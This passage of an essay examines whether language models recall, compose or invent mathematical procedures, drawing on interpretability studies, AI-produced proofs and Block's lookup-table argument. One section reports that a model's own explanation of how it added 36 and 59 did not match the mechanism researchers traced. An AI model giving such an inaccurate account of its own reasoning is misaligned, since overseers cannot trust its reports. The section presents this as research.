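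They checked the technique on a smaller scale by retraining. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, some of which need arithmetic. Accuracy was 57% when they removed 2,000 random examples before training, and 38% when they removed the 2,000 with the highest influence scores. So the scores identify examples that matter, at least in fine-tuning. However, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, got poor results in most of the settings they tried, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour correspondingly.

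Two years later, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or stated a certain fact, and trained small models with and without those sentences. If only the model trained with the sentences learned the pattern or fact, those sentences must have taught it, and a good technique should rank them near the top. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For another it was only 30%, and for facts at most 35%.

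The misses were usually still relevant. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% of the top-ranked sentences in one test mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A model may therefore have learned an answer from documents that don't rank near the top, which weakens the inference from the missing answers in the Cohere study. The contrast between facts and mathematics is harder to dismiss, because Ruis and colleagues used the same technique for both. It could still be misleading if the technique works less well for mathematics, which Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test.

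Changing the training data gives better evidence than ranking it by influence. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence scores to choose the difficulty of fine-tuning examples. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 20%, which is only three more problems out of 30, and its score on a programming test from 33.8% to 35.3%. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. This fits the idea that models can learn general ways of handling information from documents, apart from any facts the documents contain.

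### How networks add

Even a perfect ranking of documents would show only where a method came from. To study how the network carries it out, researchers look for circuits, small groups of components that together perform a computation. They test a proposed circuit by intervening, for example by giving a component the activity it had on a different problem and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Researchers found look-ahead inside chess networks in a similar way.

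Intervention is necessary because a component can contain information about the answer without contributing to it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines ten components of Llama-3-8B as it adds three numbers. Two of them carried a strong signal about the answer but were redundant.

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the probability of every answer that fits it. One such pattern, according to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), is that the result is divisible by 5. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the probability of multiples of 5, another of odd numbers, and a third of numbers from 91 to 99. The only number that fits all three patterns is 95.

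This leaves open how a neuron can respond to a property of the result before the network has the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose an answer. They found that three language models represent numbers as positions on several circles at once, together with a straight line for overall size. On a circle with period T, the number a is the point

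(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)).

The network adds two numbers by adding their angles, as in the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. A circle with a period of 10 is like a clock with ten hours. On it, 36 is at 6, and moving forward by 59 leads to 5, so the sum must end in 5. A circle with a period of 100 gives 95. In the model studied most closely, layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

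At some layers, a circle-and-line description with nine numbers fitted the network's activity better than a standard statistical summary with 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider this compelling evidence for the clock method. It is stronger evidence about how the network represents the sum than about how it computes the sum, since a lookup table could also produce answers in that form.

These accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. For example, a neuron that responds to multiples of 5 could be taking its input from a circle with a period of 5. *Modular Arithmetic* confirms by intervention that models have separate circuits for different digit positions. It also says there is still no unified understanding of how language models do basic arithmetic.

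### The model's own account

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of the network with a substitute whose components are easier to interpret, followed the contributions from one component to the next, and tested the results by intervening in the original network. They found one main path that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, which together gave 95.

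When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add separately. A plausible description of a procedure is therefore poor evidence that the model used it. People also often misreport the causes of their own judgments, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. The researchers said that Anthropic's method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

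The model explained this sum only after answering it. If a model writes its steps first, later steps can depend on them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested this with 100 additions. When a model had to answer after receiving two-thirds of its own written reasoning, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 89% when it received all of it. It evidently needed the last third, though that part may often have contained the answer. The researchers also tried twice to identify and alter the network's internal representation of carrying. Neither attempt worked, but they point out that this doesn't show the representation is absent.

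### When partial rules make a procedure

By definition, a procedure can include more than one sequence of steps. Suppose Claude's estimate is never more than 4 away from the true sum. Only one number within 4 of the estimate has the right last digit, so the two paths together always give the right answer. Together they are then a procedure for every sum on which the estimate is that accurate.

Unlike the school method, a model's mechanism for adding does not necessarily work for all numbers. For eight-digit numbers, estimating the sum to within 4 is nearly as hard as computing it exactly. Knowing the mechanism can help predict where a model's sums will start to go wrong, though it can't rule out every alternative to "plus" in the style of Kripke's "quus".

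The parts of such a mixture can also apply beyond the sum in which researchers find them. Anthropic's researchers found that a component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted a journal volume's year from its number. This makes the component more like a small procedure than a stored answer to 36 + 59.

Other mixtures cover much less. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small model solved single-digit problems missing from its training data, such as 5 + 7, but its accuracy fell sharply when the numbers went up to 19. The researchers conclude that it hadn't learned a general arithmetic procedure. By the definition used here, it had learned at most a procedure for single-digit problems.

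Success on new problems doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a general procedure. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), a model with 70 million parameters learned to find the largest of 30 numbers, each picked at random from 0 to 99. After training on fewer than 3,500 examples, it got 60% of new lists right. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so the researchers are surely right that it hadn't memorized them. But a model could also get about 60% right by answering 99 if the list contains 99, otherwise 98 if it contains 98, and otherwise 97. That works whenever the largest number is at least 97, which has probability 1 − 0.97³⁰. Nobody has shown that the model did this, but it would explain the score without a procedure for finding the largest number.

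Recall and computation can also be hard to separate within one network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small models on four-digit additions, some with deliberately wrong answers. The models memorized the wrong answers but still added correctly on new problems. Their general mechanism for addition kept working even when they gave a memorized wrong answer, and the memorization depended on it. Neurons in the higher layers then shifted the output to the wrong answer. The network recalls such an answer, since no correct method of addition leads to it, but still uses its addition procedure to produce it.

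## Whether mathematics produced by AI contains new methods

When a model solves a problem nobody had solved before, it can't have recalled the answer, and the result is new in history as well as to the model.

An AI's solution to an open problem may still use an old method. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, one that everyone had missed. They borrow a scale from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as real research. Solving an open problem therefore rules out recall of the solution, but the model may still have retrieved, composed or invented the procedure it used.

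### From finding papers to finding proofs

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. A problem can stay listed as open because the people who keep the list haven't seen the solution.

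New arguments followed within months. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the Fields Medalist Gowers (2026) recalls that people could at first laugh off the models' solutions because many were already in the literature. He then watched ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produce what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical help from him.

Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, whose solution he calls a watershed. One is the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's proposal that the maximum number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the conjecture.

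Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence translated the disproof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recounts that the translation showed that a profound theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. The model had applied a known theorem to a problem in geometry. This seems to be the proof that Quanta Magazine describes as using a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Related techniques solved other important problems within days, so the combination was reusable even though its main component was already known.

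### Two proofs from a fixed list

Companies announce their models' successes but seldom their failures. To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, in a single attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

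Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and models together had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many through a single OpenAI release that month.

One of Astra's five is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with edges joining some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. The conjecture states that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices.

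Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put the vertices in a row and count the neighbours of the first one, meaning the vertices that share an edge with it. Do this for all n! possible orders and add up the results. Each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and each edge makes two vertices neighbours, so a graph with m edges gives a total of

2m(n − 1)!.

The second count uses the tree. When k = 3, the only tree is a path of two edges. If the first vertex has two neighbours, it is the middle of such a path, so in a graph without the path each order adds at most 1 and the total is at most n!. Comparing the two counts gives m ≤ n/2, as the conjecture requires. For larger trees, induction (deriving each case from smaller ones) shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n! if the tree is missing, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

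Counting in two ways and induction are among the first techniques that students of combinatorics learn. The new part was finding a quantity that lets the two be combined for every tree. The proof composes known techniques, but in a way that mathematicians had not found in six decades, although they had proved many special cases. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

Another of the five concerns colouring a graph's vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which any part with n vertices can be coloured with two colours after deleting at most f(n) edges, where f grows without limit. They suspected that, however slowly f grows, some of these graphs need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if f grows slowly enough.

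Its proof deletes a few edges to remove the shortest odd cycles, then a few more to remove longer ones, until two colours are enough. It then restores the edges in stages. Because each stage restores only a few edges, one can repair the colouring with a third colour, controlling where that colour appears so that the next repair is also possible.

This argument is also elementary, and again it is new in its arrangement. Astra solved the problem in all six attempts, using what Adamczewski and Bloom provisionally count as three distinct arguments. If it had been repeating one forgotten solution from its training data, we would expect the same argument each time. Another of the five problems concerns how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph. Bloom says it will take time to work out how the proof relates to earlier research.

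### New algorithms

AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, both from Google DeepMind, use a language model to propose programs and keep the ones that score best. Gangloff (2026) notes in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that nearly all their headline results are constructions. Some of these concern the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for coins on a table and 12 for balls in ordinary space, but in most higher dimensions mathematicians know only bounds. Finding an arrangement with more balls raises the lower bound, and a program can check the arrangement by calculating distances.

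AlphaEvolve also found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Such an algorithm is a procedure, so if nobody had it before, finding it counts as invention, even though people designed the search.

OpenAI has since claimed much larger advances of this kind. The school method for multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, the company presented a proof in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is 2.25. For n = 1,000, that would mean about 5.6 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors, which could be very large.

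AI systems can produce new procedures in the form of algorithms. It is harder to judge whether they also produce new methods of proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of those and special cases of another 27%.

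OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of errors within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 others that the company had repaired by 10 October. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that still only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, in the rest.

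A Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. The written paper can also differ from the Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that this happened with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. Someone judging the method from OpenAI's paper may therefore be judging a different argument from the one the computer checked.

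Experts have little other evidence to examine. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The quality of the writing varies greatly, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. The physicists don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which was unpublished at the time.

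The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except its great complexity, and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On his account, the model succeeded mainly by completing a known approach. That would make this proof closer to retrieval than the Erdős–Sós proof is, though completing the programme may have required new steps that the committee has yet to describe.

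### Searching widely and knowing where to look

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) writes that experts are often amazed at first by the models' solutions, then decide that the approach was not all that novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with the right small hint. The hint in the radiation experiments had a similar effect.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's system generated the mathematical arguments for the ten results of August 2026. But experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

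Gowers suggests that the models succeed because they know a lot of mathematics and can try many unpromising ideas quickly. He thinks human mathematicians still have a better "nose" for which approaches are worth pursuing. This could explain why the models' most famous results up to August were mostly examples and counterexamples, since one can often find these by trying many constructions. In the October release, however, only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so if the rest are correct, models can also prove many general statements.

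For Gowers, a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would be a sign that a model had gone further. The card game Set contains a version of this problem, where players look for three cards that are all the same or all different in each feature. The largest group of cards without such a triple has 20 of the 81, and the general problem is to determine how this maximum grows with the number of features. FunSearch found larger groups than were previously known. The 2016 proof gave a much lower ceiling on the size of any such group, using a method that Gowers had never thought of trying and that other mathematicians quickly adopted.

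### Gangloff's four kinds of invention

Gangloff argues that we can't sensibly ask whether AI is capable of mathematical invention in general, because mathematicians have found new concepts in at least four ways:

- Reflexive invention turns a practice into a mathematical object. Alan Turing did this in 1936 when he defined a machine modelled on a clerk following a rulebook.
- Analogical invention borrows a structure from science. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai, for example, adapted entropy from physics to distinguish abstract systems that change over time.
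- Problem-driven invention produces a concept as a by-product of solving a problem. Abel's proof left open which fifth-degree equations have solutions in terms of arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois answered this by studying groups of permutations of an equation's solutions, which became the subject of group theory.
- Bridging connects distant fields. In 2021, a neural network found a correlation between two kinds of measurement on knots, and mathematicians then worked out and proved the theorem behind it.

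Gangloff also distinguishes two reasons for pursuing a conjecture. Some conjectures generalize a pattern. The Collatz conjecture, for instance, is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Mathematicians pursue others for what they would prove. Gerhard Frey proposed that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a curve with impossible properties, so mathematicians set out to prove that no such curve could exist.

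Gangloff thinks current models recombine known techniques and search for objects of a kind that the problem specifies. In his view, they can therefore find a better arrangement of balls but could not have arrived at group theory, however long they searched. He expects skill at one kind of invention not to carry over to the others, and wants test results reported separately for each kind.

Separate scores would be useful even if Gangloff is wrong about the limit. His evidence for it is a pattern in the results up to August and the finding that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove they can only recombine. He also grants that every new definition consists of existing primitives. A search through definitions could then reach a new kind of object, much as Wiggins described transformational creativity as a search through rules. Gangloff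 replies that someone must first decide to search there. That may be very hard for a model, but he hasn't shown that it is impossible. He calls his view a bet, which he would lose if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful.

Root.cz reports a possible new method. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions are hard to compute. The site notes that several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers in any number of dimensions), and infers that AI is creating general tools. A new tool that shortened several proofs would add to the methods mathematicians have. But researchers studied the geometry of tensors for such problems long before 2026, so the shared framework may not be new. There is also no public record of a full human check of the proofs.

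Other enthusiastic judgements are less informative about methods. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of the October release the start of a new era, and Noga Alon of Princeton says the models are dramatically changing how people do research. Both could be right even if the models used only familiar techniques.

### Judging human proofs the same way

Hardly any human proof would contain a new method if a new method could have no known parts. In 1981, Efim Gluskin determined how far apart two n-dimensional spaces can be, in a certain sense, by choosing the spaces at random. Gowers calls the idea beautiful and highly influential, yet Erdős had made random constructions famous decades earlier. Even the cap-set proof used polynomials, which mathematicians had already applied to related problems.

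A fairer standard is whether the arrangement is new and other people can reuse it. The unit distance proof seems to meet this standard, and the Erdős–Sós proof may too, if its way of counting helps with other problems. By the same standard, much published human mathematics would count as applying known methods.

Gowers's standard is much higher, and his example was ten years old when he wrote. If people produce such proofs only rarely, the absence of one from a few months of AI mathematics is weak evidence that models can't produce them. The October release makes that evidence somewhat stronger, because hundreds of results give many chances for a surprising method to appear, but mathematicians have understood few of those proofs well enough to notice one.

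Reviewers may also look harder for precedents when they know an AI wrote the proof. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, thirty referees assessed 39 AI submissions double-blind, for novelty as well as correctness. Mixing human proofs into such a pool would show whether experts who don't know who wrote each proof find the AI methods less original.

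## Which of the distinctions can be tested

Referees who don't know who wrote a proof can judge whether its method is new to mathematics, but they can't tell from the proof how its author arrived at the method. Every test that scores only answers has the same limitation, because a solver could in principle have looked up every answer it got right.

### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used this point against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so programmers could in principle list all those in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far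 and types its next line. The machine could respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

The argument also applies to algebra. Suppose one pupil solves ax + b = c by subtracting and dividing, while another looks up the answer in a table of every such equation in which a, b and c are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Within that range, the two pupils give identical answers. We can therefore never determine from a finite set of answers how a solver produced them.

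One objection is that Block's machine couldn't exist. By his own rough estimate, it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair reply, but anyone who wants to know how an actual model works can ignore machines that couldn't exist.

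### What a limit on size adds

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a machine like Block's could sustain a conversation. A conversation that carries n bits of information is one of about 2ⁿ possibilities, so a complete table doubles in size with every extra bit. Shieber estimates that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is about 2⁶⁶⁴. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the largest table the universe could store would cover fewer than 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech.

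A later calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) allowed for the time signals take to cross the table, which cut the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a one-mile radius and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

A machine with an incomplete table might still do well by luck, so Shieber adds a statistical argument. Suppose the machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it handles more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100. The weak point is the assumption of random choice, because judges tend to ask the same sorts of things, and a table of common questions might do well with them.

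Equations avoid this problem because researchers can pick the numbers at random. There are about 10¹⁸ equations of the form ax + b = c with positive whole numbers of up to six digits. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if it used only one bit per equation and stored nothing else, it could cover at most 1 in 62,500 of them, so if it solves 100 random ones, it isn't looking up the answers.

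Pruss (2024) suggests building such a limit into the Turing test by restricting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten or so of a person's. Block had already replied to proposals of this kind that a limit on resources is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so accepting one means conceding his point. He is right, but it is much easier to check how much memory a machine has than how it works.

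His suggestion of a hybrid machine, which would combine a smaller table with a bag of conversational tricks, is more troublesome. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that people who appeal to lookup tables must mean exhaustive ones and can't rely on vaguely imagined tricks. That rule is reasonable for debating Block's argument, but a language model might well be a hybrid, since models seem to do arithmetic partly with rules that each cover a limited range. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes Block's machine as its null hypothesis about language models and concludes that rejecting it depends on studying how they learn and what happens inside them. Size alone is enough to rule out a complete table, but ruling out a hybrid may require looking inside the model.

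Some philosophers and computer scientists draw a stronger conclusion from size. They argue that a compact, efficient program could hold a conversation only if it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Scott Aaronson, who describes this argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), finds it extremely interesting but is reluctant to say that efficiency could make a program sentient. Compactness implies much less for narrower tasks. A tiny program that subtracts and then divides can solve every linear equation without being able to learn anything. In such cases, a limit on size is evidence only that the solver has a procedure.

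*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) turns the contrast between tables and procedures into a definition. A system knows a domain if its description stays the same size while the number of answers it can give grows without limit, and it memorizes if the description has to grow too. An electronic circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length needs more parts for longer ones, so by this definition it computes sums without knowing addition. The same is true of the models whose accuracy collapsed on long additions. Nobody can test an unlimited range, but Choi thinks a large enough one will do in practice.

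### Recall or a procedure?

Researchers can change the numbers in 3x + 5 = 2 to find out whether a solver recalled the answer or used a method. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 and so doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12. Researchers have to know that the solver hasn't already memorized the answer to the new problem, and using random six-digit numbers makes this nearly certain.

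Some problems, such as finding a proof, have no numbers to change. For these, researchers can use problems written after the model's training ended, if they know the date of its latest training data and prevent it from searching the web. But a recent problem may be an old one that somebody has reused.

The main confound is that new numbers can make a problem harder. A model that solves 3x + 5 = 2 but fails on 48,317x + 5 = 2 may be able to apply the method but get the division wrong. Asking it separately to divide −3 by 48,317 would help show whether division caused the failure.

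Failures are harder to interpret when a test changes the wording of a question than when it changes the numbers. Nwadike and colleagues define memorization as the near-exact reproduction of text that a model has seen, which typically works only if the wording changes little. They also describe the "reversal curse", in which a model can answer a question about a relation in one direction but not in the other. A model that fails after a rewording may therefore have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it from the new question.

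Højer proposes measuring how much a model's next-token probabilities shift after a change that preserves a problem's logic, such as replacing x with z. A large shift would be evidence that the model is not using a general method, but a small shift is weaker evidence that it is, because a lookup table could contain both versions.

The speed of an answer is a poor guide to whether it was recalled or worked out, because a procedure can be faster than recall. Aaronson points out that you can immediately see that 83,190 is not prime, although you have probably never come across that fact. You have probably come across the fact that 91 is not prime, yet it may take you a while to remember it.

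### A known procedure or a new combination?

A solver composes a solution if its repertoire contains the parts but not their combination. To check for the parts, researchers need to test whether the solver can carry out each one separately. The models that Shelat and colleagues tested, for example, knew the theory of automata but might have been unable to perform some step of building an automaton. Their failures on the new problems may have come from individual steps rather than from combining them.

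Showing that the combination is absent from the training data is much harder. Researchers who have a model's training data can search it, but a search for particular words will miss the same combination in another notation. Yuan and colleagues made up functions with meaningless names, so they could be sure the model had never seen those functions combined.

Researchers usually can't check whether a commercial model saw a combination of methods in training, because developers seldom publish the training data. Influence functions can't replace the data because they need it too. Shelat and colleagues looked for their hand-written problems in textbooks, code repositories and the top 100 Google results, but acknowledge that they can't guarantee the problems were absent from training. Ordinary algebra is unsuitable for testing composition in these models because textbooks are full of simultaneous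 equations. When a commercial model succeeds on a combination that looks new, it may have joined two methods itself or retrieved one that already joined them.

A solver can also get the right answer without combining anything. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Dziri and colleagues showed in 2023 that high scores on compositional tasks can hide pattern matching, which fails when the problems change systematically. For example, a solver could find the solution to 2x + 3y = 12 and x − y = 1, which is x = 3, y = 2, by trying small whole numbers. Replacing 12 with 13 keeps the algebraic steps the same but changes the solution to x = 16/5, y = 11/5, which is hard to guess.

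Failures also need checking, because errors in single steps add up and can make a solver fail even if it can combine the steps. A score well below what its accuracy on the individual steps predicts suggests that it has trouble combining them. Researchers can then tell the solver which methods to use, as in the experiments with the fortress story, to see whether it had failed to think of them.

### A new combination or a new procedure?

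To show that a solver invented a procedure, researchers must first show that it didn't already have it. If the solver fails n independent attempts at a problem, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3/n, because a chance of 3/n would produce n straight failures only about 5% of the time. For instance, 1,024 failures suggest a chance below 0.3%. The bound never reaches zero, so researchers can show that the solver was very unlikely to succeed, but not that it lacked the procedure.

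The solver must then succeed without getting the method from a teacher or a text, and it must use the method again on new problems. With a language model, researchers should test this in a new conversation. If the model keeps notes in a file, they must also decide whether the file is part of the solver.

Finally, when the solver treats the new method as a single step, later solutions should become shorter, as they did with DreamCoder's functions but would not with a collection of separate answers.

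The results on DELTA's factory puzzles come close to meeting these conditions, but the model may already have been able to write the same automaton in a familiar notation. The main confound in testing for invention is that a solver may already have a method but rarely use it, or not recognise that it applies.

The result also depends on which primitives the researchers choose. Suppose a solver works out that it can solve ax + b = c by subtracting b and then dividing by a. If its primitives are the four operations of arithmetic, it has learned a new procedure. If they include "undo the operations in reverse order", it has only applied a procedure it already had. If they include "try every short sequence of operations", it could always have found this method, and storing the method only saves it from repeating the search.

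Choi accepts that the measure similarly depends on the domain and on the level at which one describes the system, and regards this as a correct reflection of what intelligence is. Researchers can still agree on a result if they list the primitives before the test. For a language model, the list could contain the operations it performs reliably without writing intermediate steps, which would at least tie the choice of primitives to the model's abilities.

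### A verdict on one solver

The table sets out the three tests.

| Boundary | Test | What one must know about the repertoire | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall or procedure | Change the numbers, or use problems written after training | The exact problem is absent | New numbers make the steps harder |
| Procedure or composition | Test each part, then a combination absent from training | The parts are present and the combination is absent | A shortcut gives the right answer |
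| Composition or invention | Look for failure in many attempts, then success without outside help, reuse on new problems and shorter solutions | The primitives, and that the method is absent in any notation | The solver had the method but rarely used it |

Suppose researchers train a small model on arithmetic and on text from which they removed every problem about an unknown number. They list the four operations as its primitives. They then explain what x stands for and give the model 100 equations of the form ax + b = c, with random six-digit numbers. The model fails all 1,024 attempts at each equation, so its average chance of success is probably below 1 in 34,000. The researchers then train it further, rewarding answers for being close to correct but never showing it a worked solution. Afterwards, the model solves 97 of 100 new equations on the first attempt.

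The random numbers rule out recall, and the earlier failures make it very unlikely that the model was retrieving a method it had all along. It gets 98% of subtractions and 99% of divisions right when tested on each separately, so we would expect about the 97% we see if it does one after the other. The model has therefore composed operations it already had. If it still solves such equations in new conversations, and later uses the method as one step in solving pairs of equations, it has also invented a procedure that is new relative to the four operations.

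Suppose a commercial model also solves 97 of the 100 equations. The random numbers again rule out recall, but the scores can't show whether the model ever composed or invented the method, which it almost certainly learned from textbooks. The two models deserve different labels for the same performance because they started with different repertoires.

### Why "genuine reasoning" has no test

Each of these tests requires a statement of what the solver had beforehand, which claims about "genuine reasoning" usually omit. Shelat and colleagues, for example, ask whether models perform "genuine symbolic reasoning" or mainly match patterns from memorized examples. If a model turns a regular expression into an automaton by the textbook algorithm, it has manipulated symbols correctly and also followed a method it learned from examples. Two people can agree on everything the model did, and one can still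 cite its success as reasoning while the other cites it as memory.

A model's failures also don't settle whether it can do more than retrieve learned procedures. A critic can say that a real reasoner would have succeeded, and a defender can answer that people fail at similar problems. The claim that the model only retrieves becomes testable once somebody specifies which procedures it has learned, for instance by claiming that it can do substitution and solve equations in one unknown but can't combine the two.

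### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of the disagreement among the seven views is only about words, meaning that the two sides expect the same result from every test and differ in what to call it. Chollet calls running a stored method a form of memory, while Rothschild counts nearly all retrieval as inference. Yet both would expect a pupil who knows the method for ax + b = c to solve 7x + 4 = 18. Chollet and the defenders of composition hardly disagree even about what to call reasoning, because both include building a program from old parts.

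Once everyone agrees on the primitives, whether a remembered composition counts as an invention is also a question about words. So is whether someone is reasoning when they add two very long numbers without trying any alternatives. Boden's distinction between exploring a space and transforming it becomes a question about words when nobody can say what the rules of the space are.

Other disagreements are about facts:

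- Chollet's claim in 2024 that deep learning alone couldn't cope with unfamiliar tasks was a prediction, and the later ARC scores count against at least its broader versions.
- On the graded view, a single solver's accuracy should decline gradually with distance rather than drop where its method stops working.
- Defenders of the search view expect some problems to require work that no amount of earlier training can replace. Limiting the work a model does on each problem would test this.
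- On the library view, stored steps should help with later problems. Emptying the library shows whether they do, as in the *ProofEvolve* experiment.
- Gangloff bets that current models can't arrive at a new category of mathematical object. Someone who regards such an object as just another combination of primitives could expect the opposite.

The regress of rules is an argument rather than a prediction, and no experiment could produce a reasoner that had arrived at all of its rules by reasoning. The dispute over the taking condition is largely about what "inference" means.

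Block denies that he is merely giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He imagines a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliant chess, but anyone who learns his method will stop taking his play as a sign of intelligence, without having changed what the word means. Block also appeals to Hilary Putnam's view that a word for a natural kind applies only to things of the same scientific kind as the standard examples, so fool's gold isn't gold, however much it looks like it.

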